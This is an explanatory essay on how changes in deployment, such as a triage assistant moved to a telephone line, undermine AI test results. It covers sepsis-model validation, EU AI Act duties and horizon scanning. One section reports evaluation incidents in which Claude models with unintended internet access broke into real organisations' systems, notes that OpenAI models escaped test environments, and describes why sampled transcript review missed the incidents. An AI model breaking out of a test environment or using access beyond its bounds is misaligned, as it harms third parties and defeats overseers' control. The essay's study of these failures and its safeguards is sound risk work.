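Many differences are harmless. If the hospital group had only opened another emergency department with similar patients and staffing, the assessor could have recorded the change in one line. The telephone line differs in all six respects, and some differences make others worse. The assistant has poorer information about people unlike those in its tests, and the nurse who used to catch its mistakes no longer speaks to the people it misses.

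### The same model with fewer urgent patients

The effect of the new population is easy to calculate. Suppose the assistant flags 90% of urgent patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These figures are rounder than those in the gate's results.

| Per 10,000 patients | Emergency department | Telephone line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent | 1,000 | 100 |
| Urgent and flagged | 900 | 90 |
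| Urgent and missed | 100 | 10 |
| Not urgent but flagged | 450 | 495 |
| All flags | 1,350 | 585 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 15% |

The number of correct flags falls by nine-tenths because there are only a tenth as many urgent patients, while the number of false flags hardly changes because most people in both settings do not need urgent care. A nurse on the telephone line has to ring six or seven flagged people to reach one who needs urgent care, and may start to treat flags as routine. To get the share of correct flags back to 67%, the assistant would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

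The telephone line can produce more unnoticed failures than the emergency department, even though a far smaller share of its callers are urgent and the number of missed patients falls from 100 to 10. In the emergency department, the assistant misses 2,000 urgent patients among 200,000 cases a year, but a nurse also sees them. If nurses notice 95% of them, 100 go unnoticed. On the telephone line, the assistant misses 300 a year and nobody rings them back, so all 300 go unnoticed, three times as many as in the emergency department.

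All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same over the telephone. They probably won't, because a call handler cannot measure a patient's blood pressure.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals in the United States have run something close to this experiment with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

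*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documentation gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

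The change of hospital does not explain the whole gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise. But results also varied widely between outside studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83, so in at least one study the model did worse than chance.

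In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It beat the old version at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning and how much from the new model design.

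Even after tuning, the sites differed too much to share one cut-off. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could alert at 37. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%.

These data also show the effect of prevalence. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but only 20% of its alerts were correct, because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters analysed. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but a sepsis rate of 6.4%, and 26% of its alerts were correct.

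The speed of a hospital's laboratory also matters. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them beforehand. At Emory, the figure was about 10%. An assessor could find this difference by asking how long a blood count takes, but not by testing the model alone.

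### Testing with the people who will use it

A model that does well on its own can also do badly when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), using large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

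The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Each participant read up to two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own, chose how to respond and named the conditions they had considered.

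When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

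The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when tested alone, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the relevant information. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, while participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct.

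Tests without human participants would not have predicted this. In some scenarios, users scored below 20% even though the model they used scored above 80% on related exam questions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

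The study's models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were not ill, and nobody knows whether fear would make them more careful or less. Comparing the participants' results with those of the models alone also exaggerates the gap somewhat, since the models received a complete written description. The comparison with the control group is fairer, and it showed no benefit from using the models. The exact percentages probably do not apply to a 2026 model, but a provider that has tested its model only without users still does not know how well people will do with it.

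The obvious test for the telephone line is to have actors phone the call handlers and act out real, anonymised cases, then count how many urgent callers the assistant flags.

### A false assumption in Anthropic's own tests

A provider can be wrong about the context even in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

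The earliest incident dates from April 2026. Anthropic found it only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had stated the assumption in every prompt, but nobody had checked it. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works poorly for something this rare, because a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before each evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs start.

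An assessor can check permissions the same way. If the hospital group says the assistant cannot close a call, someone should log in with the assistant's account and try to close one.

### How a provider learns of a change

The provider usually does not work at the hospital, so it has to find out about the telephone line indirectly.

A contract can require the deployer to report changes before making them, but this works only if the hospital's staff know which changes they must report. A manager would have to guess what "material changes of use" covers, so the contract should list these changes, such as a new patient group, a new data connection or a step that a nurse no longer performs.

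Usage data don't depend on anyone remembering to report. If the provider hosts the assistant, it would see the caseload jump from 200,000 a year towards 500,000, with the vital signs missing from most of the new cases. But once the score reaches the hospital's screen, the provider cannot see whether a nurse reads it or what happens to the patient. If the hospital runs the software on its own machines, the provider may get no usage data at all.

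Questionnaires can cover what happens away from the screen, but the answers depend on the question and on who answers it. An IT manager asked "Is there human oversight?" will probably say yes. The manager would find it harder to answer "Who sees a patient with a low score, and how soon?" without asking a nurse. Even then, people tend to describe the official procedure, which may not be what happens on a crowded night shift.

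Incident reports describe real harm, but they come late, and only if someone connects the harm to the system. A caller who gets a self-care message and later collapses may go to a different hospital, where nobody knows an AI system handled the call. So a lack of reports is weak evidence that a new use is safe.

### Changed use under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a change of use can also change who is legally responsible. The AI Act's main product requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage. The provider of such a system must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets those requirements for a stated intended purpose. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

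According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

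The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help its successor by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. However, Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* warns providers of general-purpose AI that simply excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service may not keep a system out of the high-risk class.

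It is unclear in practice what counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer's hiring tool. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, the answer is uncertain, though the risk may change even when the code and training data do not. The paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the line is drawn.

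Schnurr also points out that the provider can influence the answer by how broadly it defines the first assessment. If the triage provider's assessment covered only emergency departments, the hospital group has probably changed the intended purpose by adding a telephone line, and so has become a provider. If the assessment also covered callers, the hospital group may not have become one. A broad assessment is useful only if the provider tested the wider use.

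Some changes raise the risk without counting as a modification of any one system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects AI systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its model, as its assessed update plan allows, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores calibrated differently from those it was tested with, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

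Reducing human checking does not change the system's legal class either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the European Commission as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The triage assistant is therefore high-risk whether or not a nurse is involved. But if the instructions for use require a nurse to see every patient, a hospital that drops this step breaks a separate rule that deployers must follow those instructions.

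That duty is in Article 26, which applies from December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The people who oversee the system need competence, training and authority, according to the text on activeMind.legal, and a deployer that controls the input data must ensure it is relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) also lists a duty to suspend use when a risk appears.

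Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a listed high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups this use could affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. If any of this changes, the deployer must update the assessment.

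These are many of the facts an assessor needs for the context comparison. But the deployer reports the result to the market surveillance authority, not to the provider, so the provider should use the contract to ask for a copy.

### Whether live monitoring would be enough

Live monitoring would show some changes in a deployer's use without all this paperwork. Anthropic now runs an automated monitor that detects when a model unexpectedly gets internet access during a test, blocks the action and alerts a person, which is far better than finding out three months later. On the telephone line, a count of missing vital signs would reveal the new population on the first day.

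Monitoring can miss a change in how the system is used, depending on what it measures. Suppose the provider tracks only the share of patients the assistant flags, using the population stability index. If callers replaced every emergency patient, that share would fall from 13.5% to 5.85%. With two bins, flagged and unflagged, the index would be about 0.07, below the customary 0.10 threshold for investigation.

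A cut in human checking may not show up in the model's data, and it would not change the gate's results. The hospital should record when a nurse sees each patient and how often nurses disagree with the assistant. Those records need interpretation, though, because a fall in disagreement could mean that the assistant has improved or that nurses have stopped checking its work.

Outcome data would show the harm only after patients had been exposed to it. If the hospital group needs a month to learn what happened to its callers, about 25 urgent callers will have received only a text message by then.

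The system can also distort the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. This could make the model look more accurate than it is, and patients whose sepsis nobody treated do not count as misses. The sepsis rate stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small at those four sites. The effect could be large on the telephone line, because an urgent caller who never speaks to a nurse may be recorded as not urgent.

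The hospital group could reduce this problem by having a nurse ring a random sample of unflagged callers. But a 1% sample would include only about three of the 300 urgent callers missed each year. That is too few to tell whether the number of misses had doubled, so the nurse would have to ring many more people.

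## Running a horizon scan

An assessor can see what a deployer has already changed by comparing the tests' assumptions with actual use. In a horizon scan, the assessor looks outside the system for changes that have not reached it yet. These usually begin as weak signals, which are early, incomplete signs that something may become important.

Some hospitals now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. If the hospital group adopts one, the triage assistant will read a different kind of note from the notes it was tested on. A horizon scan could detect the spread of scribes at other hospitals. A forecast would estimate how likely the group is to buy one within a year, but somebody has to think of the question first. Monitoring might show the notes getting longer once the scribe was in use, and incident response would begin after the assistant had misjudged a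 patient.

Horizon scanning is often the first stage of foresight, the long-range studies that governments and other organisations use to prepare for several possible futures. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Beyer and colleagues (2023) write in *Looking at the fringes of MedTech innovation* that foresight opens a debate before an organisation settles its strategy, while a scan identifies emerging issues that call for a plan of action. Health services had a practical reason to scan because, according to *'Early warning systems' for identifying new healthcare technologies* (1999), new treatments and devices often arrived in an uncontrolled way that caused needless confusion or expense. Health agencies also look for new uses of existing treatments, as *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* notes. Providers of AI systems can easily miss new uses of their systems. Conservation scientists ran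 their first global scan in 2009 and have repeated it annually.

### One cycle of a scan

The first step in a horizon scan is to define its scope. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues, 2026) recommends that those running horizon scans in health specify the time horizon, the kind of innovation, the patients concerned, the data sources and the people who will use the results. The triage provider could cover most of this by asking its release team what could change in the next twelve months that would make its test results wrong for this hospital group's emergency patients.

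The choice of time horizon needs a reason. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues reviewed 49 papers in 2023 and found horizons ranging from 18 months to 29 years, but few papers explained the choice. They suggest matching the horizon to the product's life cycle, which is 18 to 24 months for medical technology. A model may be replaced sooner than that, but hospitals buy software slowly and laws take time to pass, so twelve months is a reasonable starting point for the assistant.

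The team then chooses its sources and collects signals. *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* describes broad searches designed to miss as little as possible, followed by screening against the scope. The team enters each signal that passes screening in the scan log, with its date, its source and a sentence on what it might change.

Next, the team merges duplicates. Under the same framework, a repeated signal strengthens the original, but that holds only if the sightings are independent. For example, two hospitals reporting the same error in products from different vendors count as two observations, but ten articles about one blog post count as one.

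The team scores each remaining signal from 1 to 5 for relevance (whether it could change a test result or an assumption behind the release) and for urgency (how soon it could do so). It should keep the two scores separate, because multiplying them can give the same result for signals that need different treatment. An urgent but irrelevant signal and a highly relevant one that can wait would both score 5.

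Finally, each entry gets a named owner and one of four decisions:

- **Ignore:** close the entry and record why.
- **Watch:** name the event that would reopen it and a date to check.
- **Review:** find out whether the signal applies to the release.
- **Act:** change the system, its tests or the way people use it.

A legal finding goes to whoever checks that the release complies with the law, and a security finding goes to whoever handles vulnerabilities. *Models of integrated care for older people with frailty* describes a similar sequence at EuroScan, an international network of health scanning agencies. Scanners detect, filter, prioritise and assess signals, then publish the results and keep them up to date. A release team has a narrower task, and publishing its findings would not complete it.

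### Scanning with and without a list

A team can organise its scan around issues it has already listed. The triage provider can use the assumptions behind its tests as its list, and search for changes in, for example, patients, staffing or connected tools. This takes little time, and two people who run the same searches should find much the same things. But the scan covers only issues somebody has already thought of, so it cannot close the gap that nuclear engineers call completeness uncertainty.

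Open-ended scanning starts with broad reading and with people in different jobs, who suggest anything they think might matter, though most of it will not. The conservation scan works this way, looking for little-known topics that could have large effects. A provider could scan its listed issues every month and hold an open-ended session twice a year with a nurse, a hospital IT manager and a security engineer as well as its own developers.

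### Where to look for AI risks

| Source | Good for | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident databases | Harm in real use, including harm from other vendors' products | Reports are largely voluntary and often say little about the cause |
| Vulnerability disclosures | A specific flaw, the affected versions and often a fix | Someone must still work out whether the product is exposed |
| Reports of AI security institutes | How models and safeguards hold up against expert testers | They cover few models, mostly the most capable |
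| Other laboratories' system cards | Unexpected behaviour in similar models, and new ways to test for it | The company chooses what to publish, usually at a launch |
| New papers | Ways a system can fail before anyone has been hurt | Many describe effects that never matter in practice |

Frontier laboratories would probably learn the most from system cards and security institutes, since these deal with models like their own. The triage provider would learn more from incident databases, medical journals and customer complaints.

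A scan of only one of these sources will miss a lot. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spain's programme for new health technologies other than drugs found 338 of them between 2016 and 2023. The largest source, PubMed (a database of medical papers), supplied only 24%, followed by the biomedical press with 22% and industry with 20%, though some technologies would have turned up in more than one source.

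Published papers can also be slow to appear. In medical technology, grey literature (material outside journals and books, here mostly from manufacturers) is the main source up to half the time. Yet the 2023 review by Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues found that horizon scanners still relied heavily on published papers, which makes it harder to find an innovation in time. The delay is shorter in AI because researchers post many papers before peer review, but an engineer's bug report may still come first.

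Software can do much of the collecting. Eleven of the reviewed papers, the earliest from 2012, used automated methods, most often text mining. A language model could also merge duplicates for the triage provider. It should not close entries on its own, because nobody would notice the signals it wrongly discarded.

### Three entries in a scan log

These entries are invented.

| Signal | Relevance | Urgency | Owner | Decision |
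| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident database: another vendor's triage tool took a normal blood pressure from an earlier visit as current and ranked a patient too low | 5 | 5 | Test lead | Act: add a test before the next release |
| Vulnerability disclosure: a flaw in a software library that opens scanned referral letters | 4 | 5 | Security lead | Review: check this week whether the assistant uses an affected version |
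| Medical journal: more hospitals are adopting AI scribes | 4 | 2 | Customer manager | Watch: review if the hospital group plans a trial; ask again in March |

The provider builds the test in the first entry by adding a normal blood pressure reading, dated a year earlier, to each of its 3,000 recorded cases and scoring both versions. An old reading should not make a patient look less urgent, but it moves the patient to a lower band in 45 cases (1.5%).

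If one patient in ten has such a reading in the notes, that is 20,000 of the hospital group's 200,000 cases a year, and the assistant would rank about 300 of them too low. The existing checks were unlikely to reveal this because the error would affect only four or five of the 3,000 test cases, too few to shift any of the averages much.

The provider changes the software so that the model receives only readings from the current visit, then runs the test again and finds no changes in 3,000 cases. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 20 patients a year. The provider adds the test to the automated gate with a limit of zero. Because the provider wrote every added reading in one format, the test can miss failures that occur with the other formats doctors use.

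### How a Delphi round works

People who score the same signal often disagree, and in a meeting the most senior person can easily settle the matter. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this. Each scorer first rates the signals alone. An organiser then sends everyone the spread of scores and the reasons behind them, without names, and they score again. The group stops after an agreed number of rounds or when the scores have stabilised. Murphy, Packer and colleagues (2007), in *Effective early warning systems for new and emerging health technologies*, used this kind of process with 13 health scanning agencies to work out what makes such a system effective.

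Suppose five people score the relevance of the AI scribes as 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5. The median is 2, so the team would probably ignore the signal. But the nurse who gave it a 5 explains that the hospital group has set aside money for new note-taking software next year. In the next round the scores are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The median is now 4, so the team adds the signal to its watch list.

In this example the scores moved because one person knew something the others didn't. Scores can also converge because people drift towards the middle, and the final numbers look the same either way. So the organiser should ask for a reason with every changed score and keep the first-round results. Anonymity doesn't correct a bias that all five scorers share. The method also takes time, so a small team might use it only for the open-ended sessions and for signals on which the first scores differ widely.

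### Whether scanning works

The first global conservation scan picked 15 little-known topics in 2009. A decade later, *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) followed their development in scientific papers and the news. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

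Eleven of the 15 topics, or 73%, therefore had at least a moderate effect. That is a respectable result for topics that few people had heard of, but the scanners were reviewing their own scan, and topics that have not emerged in ten years may still emerge. The counts also cover only the topics that the scan selected, so a scan that listed only microplastics would have scored 100%, however much it missed.

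Counting misses as well means finding out what happened to the items that scanners passed over. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004), Simpson, Hyde and colleagues did this for Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which tried to predict the new health technologies that would have a large impact. They treated each prediction like a diagnostic test and compared it with experts' opinion of the technology's impact three to five years later.

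| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technologies with an impact that the centre had predicted (sensitivity) | 71% | 36–92% |
| Technologies without one that it had correctly dismissed (specificity) | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictions that proved right | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictions that proved right | 98% | 92–99% |

These figures imply that only about 6% of the technologies had an impact. Out of 100, the centre would have flagged about four of the six that had an impact and 25 of the 94 that did not. False alarms outnumber correct flags because so few technologies have an impact, just as the assistant's telephone line produces false alarms because few callers have urgent problems.

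Simpson and colleagues call this accuracy acceptable, but for a release team that depends on how much time a false alarm wastes. Six wasted checks for each useful one are acceptable if a check takes an hour, but not if each one delays a release by a month. The sensitivity is much less certain than the specificity. Five correct predictions out of seven would produce its interval of 36% to 92%, so one more miss would have changed the result a great deal. Technologies that the centre never noticed are presumably missing from the figures, because there was no prediction to check.

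Simpson and colleagues add that the warning can change the outcome, since such systems exist largely to help control how a technology spreads. The triage provider will face the same problem. Its new test may prevent the blood pressure error, and a later reader of the log could then mistake the entry for a false alarm. The log should therefore record what the test found, including the 45 cases, as well as whether any patients were harmed.

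The Spanish programme offers weaker evidence. In a preliminary analysis of its main sources, 31% of the technologies it found went on to receive a full official assessment, three years after the scan spotted them. That is useful notice, but an assessment shows only that officials thought a technology was worth studying, and the scan itself may have encouraged that view. The figure also leaves out technologies that the scan missed.

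Evaluations like these are rare. In 2004, Simpson and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to measure the accuracy of a health early warning system. Two decades later, Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues were still calling for periodic evaluation. Most scan reports leave out the information an outsider would need to score them. When Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues checked 17 British health scans from 2017 to 2024 against a new reporting checklist, all 17 explained why the scan was done, but none reported how certain its findings were, the risk of bias in its evidence or what data were missing. The researchers were assessing their own organisation's reports against a checklist written afterwards, so some low scores were inevitable. Still, without stated confidence levels, nobody can check how well calibrated the scanners were.

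All these figures come from health and conservation. AI changes faster, which could make a scan more useful or leave it permanently behind.

### What frontier companies commit to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on whether AI companies promise to scan at all. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it and 100% if the framework meets the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

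One criterion is whether a company's risk indicators, the measurable signs it uses to judge the level of risk, also track changes in the external environment. Examples include more successful cyberattacks that use AI, a change in who uses the model, and better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). Three other criteria deal with risks that nobody has listed.

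| What the framework should commit to | Best scores | Companies at 10% or below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track changes in the external environment | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | 10 of 12 |
| Search for unknown risks before release | None above 10% | 12 of 12 |
| Search for new risks after release | Meta and Cohere 50%, G42 25% | 9 of 12 |
| Feed new risks back into risk models | Meta 75%, G42 25% | 10 of 12 |

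Google DeepMind's 50%, the best score for tracking the external environment, looks generous. The company earned it for considering "model independent information", but the example that Stelling and colleagues quote is its own progress in speeding up AI research, which isn't really external. Meta earned 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest overall scores, both got 0%. This criterion makes up only about half a percent of the total, so overall scores barely reflect how well a company scans.

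Cohere's framework describes continuous monitoring to identify risks, mostly security vulnerabilities, but scores 0% for feeding new risks back into its risk models. Meta has a process for this, which can add entirely new risk domains, but it starts only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, which is late for an early warning. OpenAI once had a stronger commitment than any of these. An early version of its framework included a dedicated workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk.

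The assessment covers written commitments, not practice. Anthropic scored 0% but still reviewed its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed an escape. One good response doesn't amount to a scanning programme, but it shows that a company can do more than its framework promises. The scores are also becoming outdated. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since been revising their frameworks. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

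I would read the low scores mainly as a lack of anything an outsider could hold a company to.

### Signs of a failing scan

A horizon scan can run on schedule for years without improving any releases. In the process that Standard Intelligence sells, horizon scanning is one of five ways to identify risks, and the provider files regular summaries of its regulatory scans as compliance evidence. These summaries show that the scans took place, but a team focused on producing them can forget to ask what anyone did about the findings.

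When a team is collecting signals faster than it can deal with them, the easiest sign to spot is a long list of entries without owners. If 50 of the log's 80 open entries have no owner or are past their check date, the team should narrow the scope or close the weakest entries, with reasons, before it adds any more.

Another sign is a list of sources that never changes. The team can count how many entries from each source led to a review or an action in the past year, then replace the least productive source. It should be slower to drop a source that covers rare but severe events, since a year without such events is normal.

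The most serious sign that a scan is failing is that it never changes a decision. Short runs of signals that change nothing are normal. But if one in seven flagged signals matters, as at the British centre, the chance that none of 20 in a row matters is 0.86^20, or about 5%. The rate may be different for AI, but a team that has reviewed 20 signals without changing a test, a limit or a condition of use should find out whether it is flagging the wrong things or ignoring its own findings.

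The team can find what it missed by checking the log for earlier signs of each incident, whether its own or another company's. If the log has no entry, the team needs better sources. If someone closed the entry as irrelevant, the scoring needs attention. The log has to keep dismissed signals so that the team can find these errors. An entry marked "watch" whose check date passed months ago suggests that its owner lacked the time or authority to follow up.

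## Reviewing a release when the law changes

Testing a model can't confirm the entries in a scan log that concern the law. For example, a European ban on certain sexual images takes effect on 2 December 2026, so an image editor that is lawful on 1 December may be unlawful the next day, even though its release tests will give the same results on both days.

A new law can move a system into a different class, add duties to the class it is already in, or change the level of risk that a provider may accept. The model behaves as before in each case, so the gate keeps applying the old limits until a lawyer has worked out what the new rule requires. A developer can then often turn part of the rule into an automated check.

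### Legal exposure and harm to people

Legal exposure is the company's risk of consequences such as a fine, a lawsuit or an order to withdraw the product. It often accompanies harm to people, but a reviewer can't infer one from the other. In July 2026, the European Union postponed its main requirements for systems like the triage assistant. That lowered the provider's exposure, but patients faced the same risk of a wrong score. Conversely, an image editor that leaves the required machine-readable mark off a picture of an empty beach breaks the law without hurting anyone.

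The draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, makes the same distinction. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". The two kinds of risk still overlap, because the draft counts breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, even if nobody is injured.

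An assessor should therefore record two judgements for each release, either of which can be enough to hold it back. With a single combined score, a dangerous release that had no legal consequences could be rated medium risk.

### The obligations register

An obligations register is a list of legal duties, with one row for each duty in each jurisdiction. The row gives the date the duty takes effect, the systems it covers, the exact legal text and the person responsible. When a new row arrives, that person decides which of these it alters:

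- the classification of a system, if the rule moves it into or out of a regulated class;
- the evidence the provider must hold, such as documentation or an outside assessment;
- the limits in the gate, if the rule changes how much risk is acceptable;
- permission to operate, if the rule bans the system or some of its uses.

If the answer is none of them, the person records why and leaves the release alone.

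Each row also needs a review date well before the rule applies, because a review on the day leaves no time to fix anything. If the image provider needs three weeks to test its editor, six to improve the filters and two to roll out the new version, it has to start by 16 September 2026, 11 weeks before the rule applies on 2 December. If the triage provider needs four months to gather evidence and nine for an outside assessment, it has to start 13 months ahead.

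The rows below all come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act.

| Duty | Applies from | System | What it alters | Start review by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Image editor | Permission to operate | 16 September 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic output, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Image editor | Evidence | 16 September 2026 |
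| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 December 2027 | Triage assistant | Evidence and limits | 2 November 2026 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Triage assistant | Evidence and limits | 2 July 2027 |

### A postponement and a ban in the same law

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS. The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to begin six days later. The omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2028, because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

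A postponement doesn't make any existing release unlawful, so the reviewer only has to correct the dates and check that nobody has cancelled useful safety work because the deadline moved. If the triage provider had planned to test Spanish-language notes by August 2026 to comply with the law, patients with such notes still need that test.

The omnibus also clarifies which systems are high-risk. An AI component that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer might therefore have to reclassify a product it had not changed.

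The ban needs a faster response because it can make a system illegal even if the system passed every test. It covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider may not market a system intended to produce such material. It also may not market a general image editor if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the editor lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people report. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

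Suppose the image editor's gate includes 2,000 requests for intimate images of real people, and the editor must block at least 95% of them to pass. It blocks 1,960, or 98%, so it passes. The provider then repeats each of the 40 requests that got through. If five of them succeed every time, the outcome is reproducible, which the 98% average doesn't show.

The case is harder if each of the 40 succeeds only one time in ten. One attempt will probably fail, but a user who tries 30 times has a 96% chance of getting at least one image. A lawyer could argue that this is reproducible too. The gate's average would be much the same in both cases, and neither result would show whether the provider responds to complaints, which the ban also requires.

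Trying to make an editor produce child sexual abuse material may be a crime, even when the purpose is to test the editor. The omnibus allows such tests where national law recognises the defence that the tester was not acting "without right", so the provider has to confirm that the defence exists in the tester's country before testing starts.

### Which rules cover the triage assistant

The assistant is an emergency triage system, which Annex III of the Act lists as a high-risk use. Providers can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, but a system that affects who gets treated first is unlikely to qualify. A provider that claimed the exemption would have to document its reasoning before marketing the system, and authorities could ask to see the documentation.

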